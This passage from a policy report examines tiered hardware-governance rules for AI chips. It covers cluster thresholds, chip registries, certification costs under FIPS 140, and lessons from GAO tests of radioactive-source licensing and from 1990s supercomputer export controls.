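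Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster that size would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations and few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips. But an internet café with 41 RTX 5090 Ds in one room would seem to count as a covered cluster. A rule aimed at frontier developers could avoid this by using a much higher total, such as the 12 million in the BIS rule on remote access, which is equivalent to about 2,500 of those cards.

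Any limit on the total would need to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability level fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 54,000 mid-tier chips this year would take 18,000 next year and 6,000 the year after. Large clusters are also much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues say governments can readily locate 100,000 chips in one data center and probably 10,000, but the researchers are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to be difficult below 100.

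A trigger based on the number of chips in one building would miss a developer that spreads its chips across several. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, which is one reason they would rather track chips than look for secret data centers. A trigger based on ownership would count all of a company's chips, including those of its subsidiaries, wherever they were. But a cloud company with 100,000 chips might rent them to 5,000 small customers, while a developer that owned no chips could rent from ten cloud companies. Chips therefore have to be counted by user as well as by owner, which for rented chips means relying on the cloud companies' records.

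A cluster trigger also can't add hardware to chips that have already been made, so it works best for duties that people can carry out. A company that becomes subject to top-tier duties when it buys its 2,501st mid-tier chip can declare the cluster, admit inspectors and keep job records. It may be able to add location checks through firmware, but it can't add a secure meter. The regulator would have to accept weaker evidence from these chips or make the company replace them, which would be very expensive.

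### What device identities would reveal

A chip registry would make it easier to add up a developer's chips. Suppose a developer buys 54,000 mid-tier chips through 60 companies, with 900 going to each. No company comes near a TPP of 12 million. If the companies are openly the developer's subsidiaries, an official can see the total by grouping the registry by parent company.

If one buyer uses 60 shell companies, the registry shows 60 apparently unrelated buyers of moderate size. Officials might notice that several share an address or a bank account. If the chips are all in one building, an inspector who asks them to attest will find that they are registered to 60 different companies, which would be hard to explain. But the inspector first needs a reason to visit. Location checks could provide that reason by showing that chips registered in ten cities were all responding from the same area.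 The two-tier model doesn't require those checks on mid-tier chips, which is another reason to support them on every chip that can attest.

Identifying the chips would reveal little if they stayed in 60 buildings and trained together over ordinary network links, because each site would look like a separate company running its own jobs. It also wouldn't help with chips that have no usable key, or that the first buyer resells without reporting the sale.

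The draft treaty also has a gap here. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest watching sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but three RTX 5090 Ds fall below that threshold. They considered registering every such chip and sale, but they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have cataloged the clusters. That is plausible under a treaty that consolidates nearly all AI chips, but it would not be true under a graduated requirement, where millions of mid-tier chips would be on ordinary sale.

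### Radioactive sources

US regulators have faced a similar problem with radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. An international system ranks quantities of these materials in five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed security rules for categories 1 and 2 and tracks them in a national system. Category 3 gets lighter treatment, even though several hours near an unshielded source could cause permanent injury, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

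The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested whether a buyer could combine category 3 sources into a category 2 quantity. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises and applied for licenses to hold a source just below the category 2 threshold. Officials visited all three sites and refused two of the licenses. At the third site, the official accepted the investigators' assurances. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that the official handed over the license at the end of the visit.

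GAO investigators ordered a radioactive source from one company, then altered a copy of the license and used it to order another from a second company. Both companies were ready to deliver, but GAO never took delivery. Together, the two sources would have been a category 2 quantity, which would have required additional security measures, as White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, acknowledged.

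GAO had found similar weaknesses in 2007, and it found more in a test that began in 2020. In that test, its shell companies used counterfeit licenses made from images on the internet, and two of three sellers accepted orders for category 3 sources, according to NRC. The test didn't try to reach category 2, but it showed that sellers still weren't reliably checking licenses with the regulator.

The comparison with chips holds best for the sellers. Each saw one order that looked acceptable, and neither knew about the other. A registry limited to top-tier chips would leave the same gap, because nobody would add up purchases in the tier below. Device identity wouldn't close that gap without sales records, because a genuine chip can be sold to a fake company. GAO's investigators likewise forged the buyer's permission rather than the source's identity.

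In other respects, accumulating chips is much harder. GAO needed two orders, while the developer in the example needs 54,000 chips, a building, 31 megawatts of power and engineers who can keep everything running for three months. That leaves far more for an investigator to find. But companies buy thousands of chips for ordinary reasons, and an American buyer needs no license to own them, so a large order is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a large quantity of radioactive material.

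In 2016, GAO recommended that the NRC track category 3 radioactive sources centrally and require sellers to confirm licenses with regulators. In 2019, according to the NRC, GAO recommended the equivalent of a cluster-level trigger, with extra security wherever category 3 sources at one facility add up to a higher category. The 2016 recommendations on tracking and license checks were both still open in March 2026, and the commission had deadlocked two to two on a proposed rule two years earlier. GAO counted 11 of its 18 recommendations to the NRC from 2012 to 2024 as not implemented.

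A government that left mid-tier chips out of its registry at first, planning to add them if buyers began to accumulate them, might wait just as long. Officials would then have to reconstruct ownership records for the chips sold in the meantime from whatever the sellers had kept.

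## The cost and complexity of running several tiers

A tier boundary is easy to write into regulation, but companies and officials then have to apply it every time someone designs, sells, repairs or updates a chip. In two older schemes, checking the equipment seems to have caused more trouble than building it. The first set security conditions for American supercomputer exports in the 1980s and 1990s, and officials adjusted them to the buyer and the machine. The second, a US government standard called FIPS 140, grades security products in four levels.

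### From design to repair

The table follows a chip through the two-tier model. It is an outline of the likely work, not a summary of any law.

| Stage | Mid-tier chip | Extra work for a top-tier chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Secret key and secure boot | A protected meter, and encrypted links if the rules restrict connections |
| Firmware | Signed attestation | Timed replies, meter readings and a list of pod members |
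| Certification | Tests that owners can't extract the key | Tests that owners can't falsify a reading or a timed reply |
| Classification | Proof that the chip is below the boundary | A decision on which features it needs |
| Export paperwork | The chip's identity and first buyer | Its approved location, and someone to call if it stops replying |
| Resale | The new owner's name, if there is a registry | The new location and a closing meter reading |
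| Repair | A new identity in the registry | The old chip's last reading, and a change to the pod's list |
| Updates | Approval of the new firmware | New tests of the meter and the timed replies |

Repairs and updates cost money for as long as the chip is in use. An operator with 100,000 top-tier chips, 2 percent of which fail each year, would replace five or six a day. Each new chip's meter would start at zero, and the final count on a dead chip might be impossible to read. If the regulator took readings every quarter, the uncounted work would average only about 0.25 percent of the total, so the regulator could accept an estimate. But an owner could hide work by reporting healthy chips as broken, so the rules would probably have to require owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer.

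The number of firmware updates grows with the number of tiers. If a designer supports four generations of chips and updates each one every quarter, a verifier has to recognize 16 new firmware fingerprints a year. If every generation has chips in two tiers, and each tier has its own firmware, that becomes 32. The designer would have to fix a flaw in the attestation code in both versions, and officials would have to decide how long owners could keep running the old ones.

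### Certification under FIPS 140

A regulator shouldn't have to take a designer's word that a meter resists tampering, so someone independent has to test it. FIPS 140 provides for such testing of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes Level 1 as basic software-only products. At Level 2, tampering with a module must leave signs, such as a broken seal. Level 3 adds stronger barriers and requires the module to erase its keys if someone opens the cover. SecureW2 describes Level 4 as fully hardened products that also resist environmental attacks, such as abnormal voltages or temperatures.

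Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a company can sell a Level 3 module to a customer that needs only Level 2. In the two-tier model, a top-tier chip likewise satisfies the mid-tier rules.

But the FIPS levels don't depend on performance. SafeLogic, which sells validated encryption software, explains that the underlying international standard has four levels because data varies in sensitivity and people use modules in very different settings. A slow payment terminal on the street may need far more physical protection than a fast server in a guarded building. The same is partly true of AI chips. An H100 in a large American data center, where inspectors can visit, needs less protection against tampering than one whose owner can take it apart in private, although both have the same TPP.

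To get a certificate, a vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module. The laboratory then sends its report to a validation program that the US standards agency, NIST, runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay a fee before the review can begin, and the report then waits until reviewers are free.

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, costs $200,000 or more and takes 18 to 30 months. For a popular chip the expense is minor, since $200,000 spread over a million chips is 20 cents each, though over 10,000 chips it is $20 each. The delay is a much bigger problem, because Nvidia brings out a new generation every year or two, and a chip that waited 30 months for approval could reach the market after its successor.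 Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the government's part of the wait grew from 647 days to 728 between one October and the following May.

Processor designers do put up with this. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) listed 244 modules in the queue in July, including the security processor in one of AMD's desktop chips. If both tiers of AI chip used the same security processor, a laboratory could test it once and test only the meter separately. A regulator could also let chips ship with a provisional certificate, though that is risky for hardware because an update can't fix a badly protected key.

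Replacing a standard can also take years, as FIPS 140 shows. NIST began validating modules under the current version in September 2020 but accepted existing certificates from the previous version until September 21, 2026. According to Encryption Consulting, that deadline applied to every level. A regulator that revised its top-tier requirements would similarly need to allow several years of overlap, or owners would have working chips that no longer complied.

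### Supercomputer safeguards

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports together. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how the Commerce Department at first worked out the security conditions for each sale informally. The department published no rules, and manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary.

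In January 1990 the department proposed something close to a graduated requirement, with three performance thresholds corresponding to different levels of security. But the required level depended mainly on the destination, and by 1992 the United States had five security levels that it assigned by country. Performance mostly determined whether a machine counted as a supercomputer.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers and measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For Tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, military buyers needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers above 7,000. Officials could attach any of 36 conditions to a license. Among other things, they could require that:

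- security staff supervise the computer around the clock and read its usage logs every day
- the exporter do all the maintenance and control the spare parts
- nobody connect the computer to machines outside the center without permission
- the buyer get approval before using more than a monthly allowance of processor time
- an independent consultant audit the site every quarter, at the buyer's expense

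Several of these conditions relied on people to do what metering and interconnect restrictions would do in hardware. The bureau estimated that each log would take five minutes and each monthly report 30 minutes, but this estimate covered only the paperwork, not the guards or the auditor.

Officials made little use of this flexibility. According to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, about 90 percent of licenses for Tier 3 countries eventually came with the same standard security plan. Buyers were likely to also need certification from their own government if they were military users or universities, or if the computer was especially powerful. For most commercial buyers, BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* required only the buyer's own signature. The 36 available conditions had become roughly two packages, which may be about as many as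 officials can manage.

Enforcement was weaker than the conditions suggest. Commerce officials told GAO (1998) that they no longer read usage logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered compliance with the security plans to be the exporter's responsibility. When officials visited, they could confirm that a computer was there but not how it was being used, and they had no special training in computers. Resale records were also poor. One company listed the purpose of several overseas sales only as "resale".

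Congress then required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a Tier 3 country. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that they had checked 104 of the 390 machines exported in the first year. They had checked one of 191 in China and about half of those in other countries. China had allowed no visits before June 1998, and a House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China reported that even afterward China insisted that its own ministries carry out the checks. The Commerce Department complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible, though GAO noted that the department had no analysis to support this.

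One of the visits led to an investigation of two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. But paper checks were much easier to do at scale. Exporters also had to notify the government of proposed civilian sales of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the government had ten days to object. In about 13 months, agencies reviewed 938 proposed sales and required licenses for 101. A graduated regime for AI chips would involve far more than 390 machines a year. Attestation would help, because an inspector could check thousands of chips in one visit, but the inspector would still need access to the building.

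The thresholds also stopped matching. In July 1999 the government announced that it would raise the threshold for advance notice from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but the legal duty to inspect computers still began at 2,000. A 5,000-MTOPS computer could soon go to a civilian buyer in China without notice or a license, but someone still had to inspect it. BIS explained that companies would soon be selling single chips above 2,000 MTOPS, and that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" separating militarily useful levels of computing power from the rest.

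The controls were not a failure overall. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which hostile countries secretly acquired and used Western supercomputers during the Cold War. Only a few companies made supercomputers then, and the machines were large, rare and expensive. Top-tier AI chips also come from a few companies, but millions of these chips exist, and each is small enough to fit in a suitcase.

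### Chips that are hard to classify

Manufacturers sell imperfect dies as slower products, so they may not know a chip's tier until they have tested it. The factory should therefore issue the certificate that states the chip's tier only after the final test.

Some chips contain several dies. Each of the two dies in a B200 has a TPP of about 18,000, so if the top tier began at 21,000, a single die would be in the middle tier, while the complete chip, at 36,000, would be in the top one. Export rules already add the dies' scores together. A feature mandate would also have to specify whether the dies share one identity. If each die had its own key, an inspector who counted keys would mistake 100 B200s for 200 chips.

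Software can also move a chip across a boundary. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D has a TPP of about 4,710, so running it 2 percent faster than its rated speed would take it past the 4,800 boundary. The problem was bigger with supercomputers because owners could add processors, sometimes without the seller's knowledge. GAO found no evidence that countries of concern had done this illegally, but recommended that the government consider either rating each computer at the highest performance it could reach or requiring manufacturers to physically block upgrades.

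Both ideas would work for chips. A regulator could classify a chip by the fastest speed its owner can unlock, ignoring only circuits that the manufacturer has permanently disabled. It would need to allow a margin for small differences, since inspecting gamers who overclock their cards would not be worthwhile.

BIS rated upgraded supercomputers as whole systems. If a buyer with a 69,000-MTOPS computer wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to apply for 209,000. This approach works badly for a server with mixed chips. If a server with one H100 and three A30s took the tier of its fastest chip, the A30s would need meters they don't have. If officials used the combined TPP instead, eight RTX PRO 6000 cards would score 64,000, almost twice the score of a B200, although each card scores only 8,000. It is simpler to let each chip keep its own tier and to cover large totals with a separate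 rule.

### Three ways to build the tiers

A designer could make different silicon for each tier, or use the same silicon for every tier and switch on only the features each one requires. A government could also drop the tiers and require the same features on every chip.

| | Different silicon | Same silicon, features switched on by tier | One uniform requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Designers, who may need extra dies | Designers put circuits in every chip, but only top-tier owners have extra duties | All owners have the same duties |
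| What happens when a chip changes tier | It can't gain hardware that it lacks | The designer can switch features on or off, unless it has disabled them permanently | Nothing, because there are no tiers |
| What an inspector checks | The model named in the certificate | The model and the state of each feature | Whether the chip has every feature and responds |

Using different silicon for two products is expensive only if they would otherwise share a die. Nvidia's L4 and H100 already use different dies, so leaving a meter off the L4 would require no extra design. The H20 and H100 would otherwise share one, so leaving the meter off only the H20 would require a separate die. A die of that size costs a few hundred dollars to make, so a meter that took up 1 percent of it would add about $3 per chip. If the separate die cost $50 million in engineering, testing and masks (the stencils that print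 the circuits), Nvidia would have to sell about 17 million H20s to recover that cost. These figures are rough, but even if the separate die cost only $5 million, the break-even point would be about 1.7 million chips.

Designers would therefore usually prefer to put the meter in both products and switch it off in the slower one. Intel has done something similar for commercial reasons by selling server processors with extra functions that customers could pay to activate later.

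The factory can permanently disable a feature by blowing a fuse, or the chip can be designed to switch the feature off when it receives a signed command, which may come years later. A fuse is more reassuring to the buyer, but a signed command lets the regulator revise its decision. Signed commands also give attackers a new target, because someone who stole the signing key could switch off the meters in top-tier chips or switch on features in chips whose owners had never agreed to them.

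Chips will change tier as regulators move the boundaries. When the supercomputer threshold rose from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) freed buyers from their old license conditions once their machines no longer needed an individual license. That was easy because most conditions were promises about buyers' behavior. It would be just as easy to stop collecting a chip's meter readings. Moving a chip up a tier is much harder if it was built without a meter, so if the tiers used different silicon, a regulator could realistically apply a lowered boundary only to new products.

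An inspector would start with attestation under any of these arrangements. If the features are switchable, the signed report has to list which ones are on, and the inspector should also run a short speed test in case someone has altered a mid-tier chip to run faster. The test would easily distinguish an H20 from an H100, which is more than six times as fast, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a TPP of 4,750 from one of 4,850, because temperature and software affect the result by more than that difference.

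A uniform requirement makes inspections simplest. Inspectors can treat any chip that doesn't respond as a problem, whatever its speed, and nobody has to calculate die areas. The requirement can also be lighter than the full top-tier package. For example, a government could require identity, attestation and timed replies on every chip but leave out meters. It would know less about the most powerful chips, but it would avoid most of the work listed in this section's first table.

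### The H20 and alleged back doors

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, or hidden ways for outsiders to access or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, and a few days later its chief security officer published an essay against building in kill switches. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August Nvidia told suppliers to pause work on it.

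Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20, and China had other reasons to object, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what buyers themselves feared, though it suggests that a foreign government can use even a proposed American mandate as a reason to reject chips.

When China objected to the location-verification law, it hadn't passed, and the chip involved, the H20, would be in the middle tier under most of the boundaries discussed here. Exempting a chip from location verification doesn't convince a suspicious government that the function is absent. Including features that are switched off would make this worse. If Chinese engineers found a dormant meter in a mid-tier chip that an American company could activate with a signed command, they could reasonably call it a back door.

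American engineers had worked on similar ideas long before. According to the Select Committee, safeguards in development in 1994 included "meltdown" software, which would stop a computer from running unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times. Another was a recorder like an aircraft's black box. None of the devices had yet proved cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat.

The committee also summarized a 1996 RAND study of electronic tags that would report where exported equipment was and what it was doing. RAND warned that every seller would have to take part, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged products. Under a graduated requirement, the same company would sell both heavily and lightly equipped chips, and some buyers would surely pick the lightly equipped ones if their performance was close enough. It usually isn't close enough for large training runs, since a developer would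 need between seven and eight RTX 5090 Ds to match the rated performance of one B200. The scale of smuggling into China also suggests that many buyers there want American chips despite any fears about them.

To earn trust, designers could publish the firmware for the governance features and let laboratories in the buyer's country examine it. They could also permanently disable whatever a mid-tier chip doesn't need. Owners can record every message their servers relay to and from a chip, so they would know when someone had asked for its location. These steps would probably satisfy a company in Brazil or France, but they might not satisfy China, because a laboratory that takes apart ten chips can't prove that the next 10,000 are the same.

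### Small buyers and researchers

The best argument for having tiers is that they can spare small owners compliance costs, many of which are nearly the same for a small site as for a large one. Suppose every site needs someone to keep records, answer official questions and deal with chips that stop replying, and this costs $8,000 a year. A data center with 100,000 chips would pay 8 cents per chip each year, while a university laboratory with eight would pay $1,000 per chip. If 20,000 small sites had these duties, they would spend $160 million a year, far more than the highest estimates for running a network of landmark servers.

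The government wouldn't get much for that money. Hospitals that had moved a server and students who had unplugged one would regularly miss replies, and following up would leave staff less time for the few sites with enough chips to train a dangerous model. In the late 1990s the Commerce Department struggled to check a few hundred supercomputers. If the government had to check 20,000 small sites, it could easily end up watching the big ones less closely than if it exempted the small ones.

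Controls can also burden researchers in ways that aren't financial. The 1996 supercomputer rules were often harder on universities than on companies. Banks, insurers and retailers usually got lighter conditions because their computers did predictable work. Officials worried more about universities because so many people used their computers for so many purposes. A university could have to set up a committee of experts to review every request for computer time, and it could need written permission before students from countries such as Iran or Cuba could use the machine. A performance boundary avoids this scrutiny because a laboratory's tier depends on its chips, not on who its students are or what they are computing.

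This protection lasts only if officials raise the boundary as chips improve. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made graphics workstations, challenged President Clinton to raise the supercomputer threshold, then 195 MTOPS, because her company's workstations now exceeded it. About a decade later, exporters had to file post-shipment reports on licensed sales to Tier 3 countries only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, a threshold almost a thousand times as high. Goodman and colleagues found that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense, and they recommended a review at least once a year. If officials set an AI chip boundary in 2027 and did not raise it, ordinary laboratory equipment would probably be in the top tier within a few years.

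Tiers also don't help a small laboratory that needs top-tier chips. A regulator could help by excusing owners of fewer than, say, 16 H100s from routine reports, while leaving the features in the chips. A laboratory that bought a sixteenth would then have to start reporting, but it wouldn't need to replace any hardware.
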